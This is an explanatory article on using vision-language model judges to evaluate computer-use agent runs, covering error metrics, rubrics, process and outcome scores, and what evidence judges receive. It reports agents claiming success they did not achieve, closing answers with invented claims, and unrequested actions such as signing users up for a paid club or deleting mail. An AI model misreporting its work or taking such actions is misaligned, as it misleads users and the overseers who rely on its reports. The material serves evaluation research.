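# Using vision-language models to judge the runs of computer-use agents

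## What a judge of computer-use runs does, and how its errors are counted

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer much as a person does, by looking at the screen and then clicking, typing or scrolling until it has done what the user asked. Such agents work in web browsers, on desktops and on phones. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls them GUI agents, after the graphical user interface, and explains that they are appealing because an agent that works from the screen can use any program a person can, including old software in banks and hospitals that other programs cannot access.

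People who build or use a computer-use agent need to know whether it did the task. Sometimes a script can check this, but often none can, so developers have a second model, the judge, review the record of the run and give a verdict. The judge is usually a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. Researchers also call it an evaluator, a verifier, an autorater or a reward model, depending on what they use it for.

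### One run, from instruction to verdict

Suppose a user writes, "Book a table for two at Lucia's on Friday at 7 pm." The agent opens a browser, searches for the restaurant and follows a link to a reservation site. It sets the party size, picks Friday in the calendar, clicks the 7 pm slot and fills in a name and phone number. Then it stops and writes back that the table is booked.

The record of a run, from the instruction to the closing message, is called its trajectory. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) writes it as $\tau = (s_0, a_1, s_1, \dots, a_T, s_T)$, where each $s$ is a screenshot and each $a$ is an action such as a click or a typed string. The number of steps $T$ ranges from a few for a simple form to hundreds for a long job. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for judges, also includes in the trajectory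 the reasoning that the agent wrote at each step.

The judge has to decide whether the user now has a table. If the agent stopped one page before the "Complete reservation" button, the user has no reservation, even though the last screenshot shows the right restaurant, the right Friday, 7 pm and a party of two, and the agent reports success.

A judge typically receives the instruction and some or all of the screenshots, and often the list of actions and the agent's closing answer too. But the evaluator that came with the web agent WebVoyager gets no action list, and a later one called WebJudge gets no closing answer. The simplest output is a short piece of reasoning and a one-word verdict. For example, the judge prompt in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) requires exactly two lines, one for "thoughts" and one for a status of "success"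 or "failure".

A judge's reasoning deserves less trust than its verdict. In a sample of verdicts that Pan and colleagues checked by hand, about 10% of the correct ones were based on incorrect reasoning. In one case, the judge correctly marked a run about food spending as a failure, but it blamed the agent for not adding up the prices. The agent's real mistake was that it never filtered the orders to include only food.

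Some judges return more than a one-word verdict. The one Rosset and colleagues built gives a score between 0 and 1 for how well the agent carried out the parts of the task, a separate yes or no on whether the user got what they wanted, and a report of where in the run each failure occurred.

A judge of this basic kind has no access to the computer on which the agent worked. Hu and colleagues describe the agent's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. The state of the environment includes files, databases, application memory and network connections, but the agent gets only an observation of that state, typically a screenshot. A judge that reads stored screenshots is even more limited, because it cannot open another page to look. Whether the reservation exists depends on the booking company's database.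 The hidden state consists of the facts that decide success but appear in no screenshot.

### When no script can check the result

A programmatic checker reads hidden state directly. WebArena, a benchmark that runs on emulated websites, has 812 instructions, each with a handwritten test, which might compare a page element with a reference value. On a desktop, the checker can be a short Python function that reads a file or a command's output from the virtual machine and returns a score between 0 and 1. These scripts contain mistakes, but an agent cannot pass them just by claiming success in its closing message.

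The restaurant booking took place on a live website, so nobody outside the booking company can check it by querying the database. Even simple questions are hard to check on the live web. He, Yao and colleagues (2024) put together 643 tasks on 15 popular sites for *WebVoyager*, but could write a stable, complete list of correct answers for only 22.3% of them. Flight prices changed, some questions had too many good answers to list, and others asked for something like a summary, which has no single correct wording.

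Scripts cannot check open-ended tasks on any platform, live or not. Sun and colleagues deliberately included such tasks in their benchmark because they expect people to ask agents to do them. Scripts also cannot check recorded runs, even for tasks they once checked well, because a script needs the machine in the state the agent left it and a stored trajectory contains only images and text.

People can read trajectories, of course, and their readings are the standard against which most studies test a judge. The trouble is the time. Sun and colleagues ended up with 1,019 labelled runs after about 800 hours of human work, which comes to some 47 minutes for each run they kept. (Three people read every run, and two senior reviewers took the ones on which they split, so this is the expensive way to do it.)

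Developers want verdicts for four purposes. A benchmark needs a verdict on each run to report what share of its tasks an agent completes. A system that makes several attempts at a task can use verdicts to choose which one to keep. A verdict on an agent's run so far can help it decide whether it has finished and can stop. In reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and reward, the verdict at the end of the run can serve as the reward, typically 1 for success and 0 for anything else.

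### The first judges, in 2024

Before model judges, researchers without a checker often scored agents by matching their actions to a person's. The usual example is Android in the Wild, a dataset of 715,142 human demonstrations on phones. The agent sees the first part of a demonstration and scores a point if it predicts the person's next action. This method penalises every other valid route to the goal and doesn't show where the agent's own choices would have led.

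Pan and colleagues showed that action matching can be badly misleading. They ran three agents on 120 of the dataset's tasks and had people judge the results. The larger of two versions of an agent called Auto-UI matched actions better, but it completed almost no tasks, clearly fewer than the smaller version. About 36% of the demonstrations the team checked had also failed, often because the person had stopped early or done the wrong task.

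Two papers introduced the model judge in 2024. WebVoyager, published by He and colleagues in January, scored its agent with a prompt that had GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-capable GPT-4, stand in for human graders and answer "SUCCESS" or "NOT SUCCESS". In April, Pan and colleagues studied the judge itself and built two versions. One gave GPT-4V the instruction, the actions and the final screenshot and asked for a verdict. In the other, a smaller vision model described the screenshot without seeing the instruction, and a text-only model used the description to reach a verdict. When the describing model could see the instruction, it tended to report relevant details that were not on the page. Excluding a weaker open model run as a baseline, the judges agreed with WebArena's own scripts on 74% to 82% of runs, and with human verdicts on about 90% to 93% of phone runs.

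They also used the verdicts to improve agents. On WebArena, they let an agent try again, up to three times, whenever the judge ruled its attempt a failure, which raised its success rate by as much as 29% in relative terms. On the iPhone, they used the judge to select, from 737 recorded runs, the steps that had moved towards the goal. Training an agent on only those steps raised the number of tasks it completed from 8 to 14 out of 52, while training on all the steps raised it to 11. These numbers are small, and the agents were weak by later standards, but both methods are still in use.

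### Counting the errors

Suppose careful human readers have correctly determined that, of 100 runs of one agent, 40 succeeded and 60 failed. A judge reads the same trajectories and accepts 38 of the successes and 15 of the failures.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run succeeded | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Run failed | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 53 | 47 | 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of failed runs that the judge accepts, here 15 of 60, or 25%. The false negative rate is the share of successful runs that it rejects, here 2 of 40, or 5%. Some authors, such as Sun and colleagues, instead report success recall (the share of successes accepted, 95% here) and fail recall (the share of failures rejected, 75%). This judge accepts failures much more often than it rejects successes, which researchers call a leniency bias.

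Precision is the share of accepted runs that really succeeded. The judge accepted 53 runs, and 38 of them had succeeded, so its precision is 72%. More than one in four of its "success" verdicts are wrong, which is a good deal worse than the 5% and 25% figures might suggest.

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 38 plus 45, or 83%. It is the most quoted figure, but it depends heavily on the mix of runs. A judge that rejected every run would score 60% on this set. Sun and colleagues had this problem on the hard part of their benchmark, where about 70% of the 284 runs had failed. The best of the 27 judges they tested had an accuracy of 69.7% there, no better than rejecting every run. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging success recall and fail recall. In the example it is (95 + 75) / 2 = 85%, while a judge that rejects every run gets 50% on any mix. The best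 judge's balanced accuracy on the hard runs was also 69.7%, so it could distinguish successes from failures to some extent.

Cohen's kappa approaches the same worry by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. The judge accepts 53% of the runs, and 40% truly succeeded. If the verdicts had nothing to do with the truth, the two would still coincide on success in 0.53 × 0.40 = 21.2% of cases and on failure in 0.47 × 0.60 = 28.2%, which makes 49.4% in all. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the judge actually covers:

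$$\kappa = \frac{0.83 - 0.494}{1 - 0.494} \approx 0.66$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Rosset and colleagues' results show why it helps to look at several of these numbers together. They tested their judge against human labels on two sets of runs, and its accuracy was 81% on the first and 88% on the second. Yet it rejected about the same share of real successes in both (32% and 31%) and accepted more of the failures in the second (8%, up from 1%). Accuracy rose because the second set had a larger share of failures, which this judge is much better at recognising than successes. The published rates imply that a little under 60% of the runs in the first set had succeeded and only about 17% in the second. Kappa fell from 0.64 to 0.58, which matches the judge's worse performance on the second set.

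Kappa also depends on the mix of successes and failures. Suppose the judge from the table keeps its error rates of 25% on failed runs and 5% on successful ones, but the agent it judges succeeds in only 10 runs of 100. Accuracy falls to 77%, precision to about 30% and kappa to about 0.35, although the judge has not changed. The two error rates are the most useful figures to carry over to another set of runs, but they hold only as long as the new failures look like the old ones, and the jump from 1% to 8% shows that new failures may differ.

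The table also gives the agent's success rate as judged, which is the number that ends up on leaderboards. The judge accepted 53 of the 100 runs, so it reports a success rate of 53% for an agent whose true rate is 40%. The 13-point gap is the 15 wrong acceptances minus the 2 wrong rejections. Because errors in opposite directions cancel, a less accurate judge can report a rate closer to the true one. A judge that wrongly accepted 15 runs and wrongly rejected 15 would report exactly 40%, with an accuracy of only 70%. That may be acceptable for a benchmark score, but not for training, where, as Sun and colleagues point out, each run's label counts on its own and errors don't cancel.

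Which error does more harm also depends on how the verdicts are used. When Pan and colleagues used them to trigger retries, their preliminary finding was that false negatives did more damage. A wrongly rejected run made the agent redo a task it had already completed, and the second try nearly always failed, whereas a wrongly accepted failure only lost the agent a chance to retry. In training, false positives do more harm because they reward the agent for failing, which is why Sun and colleagues single them out as the harmful error. If the verdicts of the judge in the table were used as rewards, 15 of every 53 rewards would go to runs that had not done the task.

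## Writing down what counts as success

The example in the last section began with 100 runs that careful readers had already sorted into successes and failures. Most runs are easy to sort. With others, two careful readers can agree on everything the agent did and still disagree on whether it succeeded. Suppose again that a user wants a table for two at Lucia's on Friday at 7 pm, and that the run ends in one of these ways:

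- The reservation site demands a login. The agent has no password, tells the user so and stops.
- Friday at 7 pm is fully booked, and the agent reports that.
- The agent books the table and also signs the user up for a paid dining club.
- The user asked for a booking through Resy, and the agent made it on OpenTable.
- The user only wanted the restaurant's address. The agent gives the right one from memory, without opening a page.

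A judge that is asked only "did it succeed?" has to make up its own rule for each of these cases. When its verdict then differs from a person's, it may have misread the screen or used a different rule, and an error rate doesn't distinguish the two. So the judge and the people who label the runs need the same written standard before either starts.

A programmatic checker also sets a standard for success, sometimes by accident. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), which collects 1,302 web-agent runs that experts labelled by hand, describes a WebArena task about the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent answered in a full sentence that named Acadia National Park, but the script failed the run because it accepted only the bare name.

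### Turning an instruction into a rubric

A rubric splits the instruction into separate criteria, each worth some points. Rosset and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, built their judge, the Universal Verifier, around a rubric. They roughly estimate that better rubrics alone accounted for about half of the judge's gains in agreement with human labels during development.

*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 200 long web tasks, compares grading by rubric with giving a single overall verdict. Each task has between 3 and 12 criteria, each with a note on how a grader should check it. On 120 runs, a judge that marked the criteria one by one, and passed a run only if it met them all, reached a kappa of 0.85 with human labels. A judge that gave one verdict on the whole run reached 0.51. The comparison favours the rubric judge, because the human labels came from people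 marking the same criteria, which the other judge never saw. However, a rubric is largely meant to get people and judges to answer the same questions.

In both projects a model writes the criteria, and models make some predictable mistakes in doing so. One is adding requirements the user never stated, which Rosset and colleagues call phantom criteria. In one of their examples, the user wanted a live music event in Nashville from Eventbrite and songs by its performers from Spotify. An early rubric also gave points for ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without those three criteria, the same run scored 5 out of 6 and passed. The prompt for writing rubrics now forbids points for anything the user did not request.

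Phantom criteria explain only part of the improvement. In another example, the user wanted the name and address of the coffee shop nearest to the cheapest well-rated hotel in Jakarta. The run scored 2 out of 8 under the old rubric and 9 out of 9 under the new one. Removing the two phantom lines would have raised the old score only to 2 out of 4. The new rubric also gave full points for finding the hotel, while the old one gave none.

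A criterion can also test the wrong thing, which lets failed runs pass. If the user asks how many people work remotely, a criterion about the number of remote job adverts will pass an agent that answers a different question.

When criteria overlap, an agent can lose points several times for one mistake. Suppose a rubric gives separate points for identifying the right neighbourhood and for searching for hotels there. An agent that picks the wrong neighbourhood loses both, even if its hotel search was fine. The Universal Verifier instead grades each step on whether it was reasonable given what the agent knew at the time. In one test, the agent had to find which member of two boy bands had the longest surname and report his net worth. It picked Timberlake, which is one letter shorter than Kirkpatrick. It lost points for that but kept the points for looking up Timberlake's net worth. The user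 still got the wrong person's net worth, so the points alone don't show whether the task was done.

It also matters when the rubric is written. An early version of the Universal Verifier wrote the rubric and scored the run in a single model call, and the model tended to write criteria that the agent had already met. Rosset and colleagues now have a model write the rubric from the task alone, before any model sees the trajectory. The evaluator in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which describes an agent trained on its own recorded runs, follows the same order.

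In *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, a model first writes criteria from the agent's instructions, then reads the trajectory and adds more. This can catch things that nobody foresaw, but it risks producing criteria shaped to fit the run. Rosset and colleagues also let the trajectory change the rubric, but only in limited ways, mainly to decide which criteria apply and to deduct points for actions the user never requested.

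### Scoring how well the agent worked

Some criteria apply only in certain circumstances. For "buy organic blueberries, or if unavailable, buy non-organic", which half applies is unknown until the run. The Universal Verifier marks such criteria as conditional when it writes the rubric, then checks their conditions against the screenshots after the run. Criteria whose conditions were not met don't count toward the score.

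The process score is then the points the agent earned divided by the points it could have earned:

$$P = \frac{\sum_i e_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

Here $e_i$ and $m_i$ are the points earned and the points available on criterion $i$, and both sums cover only the criteria that apply to the run. Suppose the user writes, "Book a table for two at Lucia's on Friday at 7 pm and tell me the cancellation deadline. If 7 pm is full, take the next free time." A rubric for this could have four criteria, one of them conditional. The table scores three possible runs:

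| Criterion | Points available | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Lucia's booking page | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reserve a table for two on Friday | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| If 7 pm is full, take the next free time | 2 | does not apply | 0 | does not apply |
| Report the cancellation deadline | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Process score | | 9/10 = 0.90 | 10/12 = 0.83 | 10/10 = 1.00 |
| Did the user get what they wanted? | | yes | no | no |

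In run A, 7 pm is free. The agent books it and reports the correct day for the deadline but not the hour. Rosset and colleagues count a process score of 0.8 or more as a success, so run A passes. If the conditional criterion had stayed in the total, the score would have been 9 out of 12, or 0.75, and the run would have failed because of an instruction that never applied.

In run B, 7 pm is full and 7:30 is free, but the agent books 8:30. In run C, 7 pm is free and the agent fills in everything correctly, but the site requires a login before it will confirm. The agent reports this and the deadline. It keeps all its points because it could not have prevented the block.

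Other benchmarks use a stricter rule and count a run as a success only if it meets every criterion. *MyPCBench* (2026), which tests agents on personal-computer tasks, gives each criterion a weight and a yes or no. It reports the average weighted score and, separately, the share of runs that met every criterion. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents notice and repair earlier mistakes, uses the same rule for success.

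The best agent that Jang and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 68.9% on the criteria but met all of them on only 44.5% of tasks. Requiring every criterion would have correctly failed run B, but it would also have failed run A over a missing hour. It also makes phantom criteria more damaging, because a single one can fail a good run.

### Whether the user got what they wanted

The Universal Verifier has a separate yes-or-no outcome score, which depends on whether a reasonable user looking at the result would consider the task done. Rosset and colleagues assume that this user cares about the main purpose of the request and forgives small inaccuracies, such as a price of \$5.95 reported as \$6, but does not forgive invented facts or purchases nobody requested.

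By this test, run A succeeded. Run B most likely failed, because the user has a later table than the one they asked for. Run C failed because there is no reservation, although the agent did nothing wrong.

Run C is the reason for having two scores. Rosset and colleagues divide the causes of failure into those the agent could control and those it could not, such as login pages for which it has no password, CAPTCHAs (tests meant to keep automated programs out), closed businesses and sold-out items. The agent loses no process points for uncontrollable failures if it reports the problem clearly, but the outcome is still a failure if the user ends up with nothing.

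The controllable causes include choosing the wrong product, reasoning badly, skipping a required step and claiming success without evidence. Giving up after one failed attempt and silently replacing a sold-out item with a similar one also count as the agent's fault. The agent loses process points for these mistakes, and it also fails the outcome if they affect the goal.

In the team's summary of typical scenarios, the two scores differ only for blocked runs, but they can also differ when an important mistake carries few points, as in Run B. When the team re-scored a GPT-5-based agent's runs on the WebTailBench benchmark, 63.5% passed on process and 39.9% on outcome. Across three benchmarks and two agents, the gap between the two pass rates was 8 to 24 percentage points.

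Measuring how often users get what they asked for requires the outcome score. The process score is more useful to a developer looking for the agent's faults, because a run can fail through little fault of the agent, for example when a CAPTCHA blocks it. *SoftwareGym* (2026), which builds practice software for training agents, has one judge score the outcome and another score the process, and adds a run to the training data only if both scores are at least 0.8.

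The drawback of the process score is that the judge has to decide whether the agent could have done better. An agent that reports "no tables on Friday" may have found the restaurant full, or it may have searched the wrong week. In Rosset and colleagues' tests, human annotators also agreed less often about process than about outcome.

### Actions the user never requested

A rubric written from the instruction alone cannot list everything an agent might do wrong. In one run, the user wanted to compare shipping costs for a car part on Amazon and AutoZone, and the agent also put the part in the shopping cart. No criterion covered that. The Universal Verifier therefore checks the trajectory once more, looking only for lasting changes that the user did not request. Such a change almost always makes the run fail on outcome, and it lowers the process score by an amount depending on its severity.

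Other projects judge side effects separately from success. Lù and colleagues asked annotators one question about whether the agent reached the goal and another about whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects. If an agent buys the requested product and several irrelevant ones, the annotators flag the side effect whether or not they count the run as a success.

Sun and colleagues rate successful runs on what they call alignment. A run gets 1 if the agent did nothing beyond the task, 0.5 if its extra actions were negligible or undone by the end, and 0 if they had a lasting effect, such as deleting mail that the user only wanted read. A run that deletes someone's mail can therefore still count as a success. Only one run in their benchmark scored 0, and they removed it as a safety concern.

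### The same run under different standards

The table applies two of these standards to the five endings from the start of this section. The endings are invented, but the entries follow from the published rules.

| How the run ended | Universal Verifier, process | Universal Verifier, outcome | OSReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login wall, reported | No points lost | Failure | Failure |
| Fully booked, reported | No points lost | Failure | Failure, on a plain reading of its rule for blocked tasks |
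| Table booked, plus a paid club | Some points lost | Failure | Success, with an alignment rating of 0 |
| Booked on OpenTable instead of Resy | Points lost if the agent never tried Resy | Probably success | Success, with an alignment rating of 0 |
| Right address, never looked up | Points lost | Failure | Failure |

The fourth row has "probably" because Rosset and colleagues assume that users are flexible about the booking site "unless otherwise stated". They do not settle whether naming Resy in the instruction counts as stating otherwise. *NorthCUA Technical Report* has a stricter rule that makes any procedure the user explicitly required part of the task, so a booking on another site would leave one requirement unmet.

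The two standards in the last row look similar but differ in some cases. Sun and colleagues fail a correct answer if the agent appears to have guessed or relied on what it already knew, instead of finding or confirming the answer in the environment. There is a good case for this, because addresses and prices change, and an agent that guesses correctly today may guess wrong another day. But the user did get the right address, and a reasonable user might never know or care how.

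The Universal Verifier also penalises claims without evidence, but its designers loosened the rule after the judge failed too many runs over minor issues. In one case, it failed an agent for saying without evidence that most courses on the learning site Coursera can be audited for free. So an agent that states common knowledge without evidence may pass the Universal Verifier and fail OSReward.

Evaluators can disagree about whether an agent told to buy something should complete the purchase. Lù and colleagues describe a run in which the user wanted to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put it in the cart and stopped, which they count as a failure because the user had asked for a purchase. The Universal Verifier's rules instead treat the last step before a transaction as a "critical point", which the agent should not cross without permission. Its rubric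 for a task to find a face wash and "buy it on Amazon" gives points for going up to that step and no further.

Under that rule, an agent could pass if it stopped one page before "Complete reservation" at Lucia's, said so, and asked whether to go ahead. The agent in the last section would still fail because it claimed the table was booked.

### Whether such disputes have a right answer

Rosset and colleagues also had one expert review 30 AgentRewardBench runs that the benchmark's annotators had passed and in which the agent had stopped within its step limit. The expert rejected 8, or 27%. This is the share of accepted runs that failed, or one minus precision in the terms of the last section, although Rosset and colleagues call it a false positive rate.

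The figure is rough because it comes from only 30 runs, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 44%. The expert also saw only runs that had passed, so the review could not find runs wrongly marked as failures. Lù and colleagues had measured their own consistency by having a second annotator label one agent's WebArena runs, and the two annotators agreed on 89.3% of them.

Rosset and colleagues show one of the 8 rejections, and that run fails under any reasonable standard. The task was to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent opened one with a phone screenshot. A dispute like this has a right answer, which people can find by looking at the run again. Some of the other rejections may come from a stricter standard.

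Other disputes are about what the user meant. These also have an answer, but only the user knows it, and the trajectory may not show it. They are best settled before the run. Sun and colleagues had people other than the author check each draft instruction, partly to remove ambiguous ones, and kept about 800 of roughly 1,500. An agent can also ask the user. Under the Universal Verifier's rules, an agent that asks for missing information passes, while one that guesses wrong fails.

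People can agree on what happened and what the user wanted but still disagree on the verdict. For example, an agent might make a booking successfully but also sign the user up for a dining club they didn't want. Looking at the screenshots again won't settle whether the run failed or succeeded with a separate fault, because that depends on what the verdict is for. A company deciding whether to let an agent use its customers' credit cards has good reason to fail the run. A researcher who wants to know whether the agent can operate a booking site may prefer to record the booking and the unwanted membership separately.

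In practice, human labels depend on a procedure for resolving disagreements. In Sun and colleagues' study, the annotators disagreed on 282 of 1,128 runs, which then went to senior reviewers. The reviewers dropped 109 runs that still had quality problems rather than force a label on them. A deployed judge cannot drop difficult runs, but the evaluator in *NorthCUA Technical Report* can mark a verdict as uncertain and send the run for further checking.

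A judge's measured accuracy depends partly on whether the judge and the labels define success the same way. A judge that applied the Universal Verifier's rule on side effects perfectly would still be marked wrong under AgentRewardBench's success labels on every run in which the agent reached the goal but also did something extra that the annotators had flagged separately.

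## Choosing what the judge sees

After agreeing on what counts as success, a team still has to decide which parts of a run to show the judge. A 50-step run produces 51 screenshots, 50 actions, often a few sentences of reasoning with each action, and a closing answer. A model can take in only a limited amount at once, called its context window, and it may overlook things long before that window is full.

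Suppose the user writes, "Book a table for two at Lucia's on Friday at 7 pm and tell me the cancellation deadline." The last screenshot should show whether the booking went through. The cancellation policy appeared on an earlier page, and a form between that page and the last screenshot had a ticked box that signed the user up for the paid dining club. Only the agent's final answer shows which deadline it gave the user.

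Showing the judge only the final screenshot, as Pan and colleagues did in 2024, takes little compute, but here it would miss both the policy and the ticked box. The last few screenshots cover more, though on a long run they can miss the same things. Showing every screenshot avoids this, but the judge then has to find one line of small print among dozens of similar pages. Selecting only the screenshots that matter takes extra model calls and fails if the selection is wrong.

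The evaluator also has to choose which text from the run to show the judge. The action log shows what the agent clicked and typed, even on pages the judge has no screenshots of, but a logged click may have had no effect. The agent's reasoning explains what it was trying to do, but it is the agent's own account, and some agents don't reveal it. The judge needs the closing answer when the user asked a question, but that answer is also where an agent is most likely to claim something that never happened.

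### All the screenshots and the closing answer

The evaluator that He and colleagues built for WebVoyager gives a model the instruction, the screenshots and the agent's final answer in a single call. If there are too many screenshots, the model gets only the most recent ones. Rosset and colleagues report a default limit of 30.

The model never sees the list of actions, so it has to work out what the agent did by comparing screenshots. It could probably do this for the Lucia's booking. It would have screenshots of the policy page, the form and the last page, and it could compare the deadline in the answer with the one on the policy page. It would also have to notice the ticked box with nothing to draw its attention there.

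### WebJudge: screenshots chosen by relevance

WebJudge comes from Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, which also introduced Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on live websites. They wanted to keep important intermediate screenshots without overloading the model, and split the judging into three steps:

1. A model reads the instruction and lists its key points. For the booking, these might be the restaurant, the party size, the day, the time and the cancellation deadline.
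2. The model looks at the screenshots one by one, writes a short description of each and scores its relevance to completing the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those that reach a set threshold.
3. The model gets the instruction, the key points, the chosen screenshots and the full list of actions, and decides between success and failure.

(Rosset and colleagues describe the number of screenshots WebJudge keeps inconsistently, as at most five in one place and roughly 30 to 50 in another.)

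WebJudge leaves out both the agent's reasoning and its closing answer. This is partly for fairness across agents, since OpenAI's Operator doesn't show its reasoning and an older agent, SeeAct, doesn't always return a closing answer. Xue and colleagues also found that closing answers often contained invented claims, which made the verdicts worse.

WebJudge cannot check what the agent told the user unless the answer appears in the action log. Otherwise, if the agent opened the right policy page but reported the wrong deadline, WebJudge could not detect the error.

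The second step needs one model call per screenshot, which gets expensive on long runs. Xue and colleagues therefore trained a small model, WebJudge-7B, to do it. Each run then needs only two calls to a large model, however long the run is.

### The Universal Verifier: screenshots matched to criteria

A single relevance score can favour whatever takes up most of the run. If four of five screenshots show booking pages and one shows the cancellation policy, the three highest-scoring screenshots may all show booking pages.

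The Universal Verifier, whose rubrics the last section described, scores every screenshot separately against every criterion. The result is a matrix with one row per screenshot and one column per criterion. Here is an invented one for the Lucia's run:

| Screenshot | Reserve a table for two, Friday 7 pm | Report the cancellation deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search results for Lucia's | 2 | 1 |
| 2. Calendar with Friday selected | 3 | 1 |
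| 3. Cancellation policy | 1 | 5 |
| 4. Contact form with booking summary | 4 | 1 |
| 5. Last page of the booking | 5 | 2 |

The verifier then selects the $k$ highest-scoring screenshots in each column. With $k = 2$, it uses screenshots 4 and 5 to check the reservation and screenshots 3 and 5 to check the deadline. The policy page is included because it is the best evidence for one criterion, even though it has little to do with the other.

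For each criterion, a model notes what each chosen screenshot shows about it. The verifier uses these notes to decide which conditional criteria apply. It scores the rubric twice, first without the screenshot evidence and then with it. If the agent earns full points for the deadline on the first pass but no screenshot shows a policy, the gap between the two scores suggests that the agent invented the deadline. If the screenshots conflict with the agent's account, the screenshots take precedence.

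Scoring every screenshot against every criterion is thorough but takes a lot of work. A run with 51 screenshots and a rubric of six criteria needs 306 relevance scores before the verifier examines any evidence. Rosset and colleagues can also run the final scoring several times in parallel and take the median process score and the majority outcome, which makes the result steadier.

### SeekJudge: a text timeline and questions about it

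*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) never shows a screenshot to the model that reaches the verdict. It splits judging into two jobs, finding the image that holds the decisive detail and reading that detail correctly, and gives them to different agents. It uses four agents, which can all run on the same underlying model.

Two of the agents turn the run into a text timeline. For each step, the Ground agent looks at the screenshot before the action and works out what the action hit, so that "click 128, 453" becomes a click on a particular button. The Condense agent compares the screenshots before and after the action and describes the change in a few lines.

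The Seek agent reads this timeline. If it has enough evidence, it scores the run. If not, it picks one screenshot and sends a question about it to the Analyze agent, which sees only that question and that image. The Seek agent adds the reply to its notes and continues, for at most eight rounds.

In the Lucia's run, the timeline might end with the agent typing a phone number, after which a "Complete reservation" button became active. The Seek agent would notice that the button was never clicked. It could check whether the last screenshot shows a confirmation number and fail the run if it doesn't.

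The Seek agent gives the run seven scores from 0 to 100, for things such as how much of the task the computer-use agent completed and how strong the evidence of success is. A small statistical model combines the scores into one number, and a fixed threshold turns that number into a verdict.

No agent reads more than two images at a time, so the largest single request stays small. For a run with 52 images, Wan and colleagues estimate it at about 12,000 tokens (the units in which models process text and images). CUAJudge, which reads many screenshots in one call, needs about 80,000.

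They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. They measured the result with F1, which combines precision $P$ with success recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The judge in the first section, with a precision of 72% and a success recall of 95%, would have an F1 of about 82%.

With two strong models, the full system reached an F1 of 74.9% on 278 runs. Without the questions, it scored 72.6%. Removing both the questions and the Condense agent's descriptions lowered the score to 67.1%. Removing the questions and the Ground agent instead gave 72.3%, so identifying what each click hit made almost no difference to the score in this test.

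These 278 runs are unusually hard to judge, because Wan and colleagues kept only those on which SeekJudge's verdict had been uncertain. A human expert who judged them without seeing the labels scored 82.2%. The full system's precision was only 64.0%, so more than a third of the runs it accepted had failed.

The procedures differ mainly in what reaches the model that gives the verdict:

| Judge | Screenshots | Text besides the instruction |
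|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues' judge | Final one | Action list |
| Sun and colleagues' default | Last five | Reasoning and action at each step |
| WebVoyager evaluator | All, or the most recent 30 | Closing answer |
| WebJudge | Those with a high relevance score | Key points and action list |
| Universal Verifier | Evidence from the best few for each criterion | Rubric, action list and closing answer |
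| SeekJudge | None directly | Timeline and answers to questions |

### Changing one input at a time

Comparing these systems as published doesn't show which choice of evidence is best. Rosset and colleagues list a different underlying model for each of the three systems they compare, so a better score could come from better evidence or a better model. Keeping the judge and the runs the same and changing only the input is more informative.

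By default, Sun and colleagues' judges on OSReward see the reasoning and action text from every step and the last five screenshots, with a red circle marking where the agent clicked.

Changing the screenshots made little difference to accuracy. Showing the last three, or the first and the last two, changed it by less than half a point, and removing the red circle did not lower it. Each judge in a smaller group was also tested with between 1 and 16 of the most recent screenshots. Accuracy varied by two or three points with no trend, and each judge came close to its best accuracy with five to nine screenshots.

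However, each of these changes flipped 5% to 7% of the individual verdicts. Sun and colleagues found that rerunning the same judge on the same input, with some randomness in its output, flipped 6% to 9%, so changing the screenshots flipped no more verdicts than the judge's own inconsistency did.

Removing the reasoning and action text had a much bigger effect, lowering accuracy by 7.2 points on average and flipping 22.7% of verdicts. The loss was several times larger on web tasks. Sun and colleagues attribute this to typed text that shows what the agent was trying to do but doesn't appear in the last few screenshots. Another likely reason is that their prompt requires the agent to answer the user's questions through an explicit action, so removing the actions would also remove the answer.

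When they removed only the reasoning and kept the actions, accuracy fell by just 1.8 points and 11.6% of verdicts flipped.

The two numbers together show how often the text helped and how often it hurt. A verdict is either right or wrong, so each flip either breaks a correct verdict or fixes an incorrect one. The drop in accuracy is the difference between these two groups, and the share of flips is their sum. For the removal of all the text:

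$$\text{broken} = \frac{22.7 + 7.2}{2} \approx 15\%, \qquad \text{fixed} = \frac{22.7 - 7.2}{2} \approx 8\%$$

| Change to the input | Fall in accuracy | Verdicts flipped | Right verdicts that became wrong | Wrong verdicts that became right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different choice of screenshots | Under 0.5 points either way | 5–7% | About 3% | About 3% |
| Reasoning removed, actions kept | 1.8 points | 11.6% | About 7% | About 5% |
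| Reasoning and actions removed | 7.2 points | 22.7% | About 15% | About 8% |

The last two columns are calculated from Sun and colleagues' averages. Some of these verdicts would have flipped anyway because the judges are inconsistent. Still, showing the judge the agent's actions clearly helps, while showing it the agent's reasoning helps only slightly overall, correcting about 7% of verdicts and making about 5% wrong. A later section explains why judges that rely on the agent's own account tend to accept failed runs.

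### When more images make a judge read worse

Wan and colleagues' test suggests that the choice of screenshots matters, at least for one small judge, though Sun and colleagues' result might suggest that it makes little difference.

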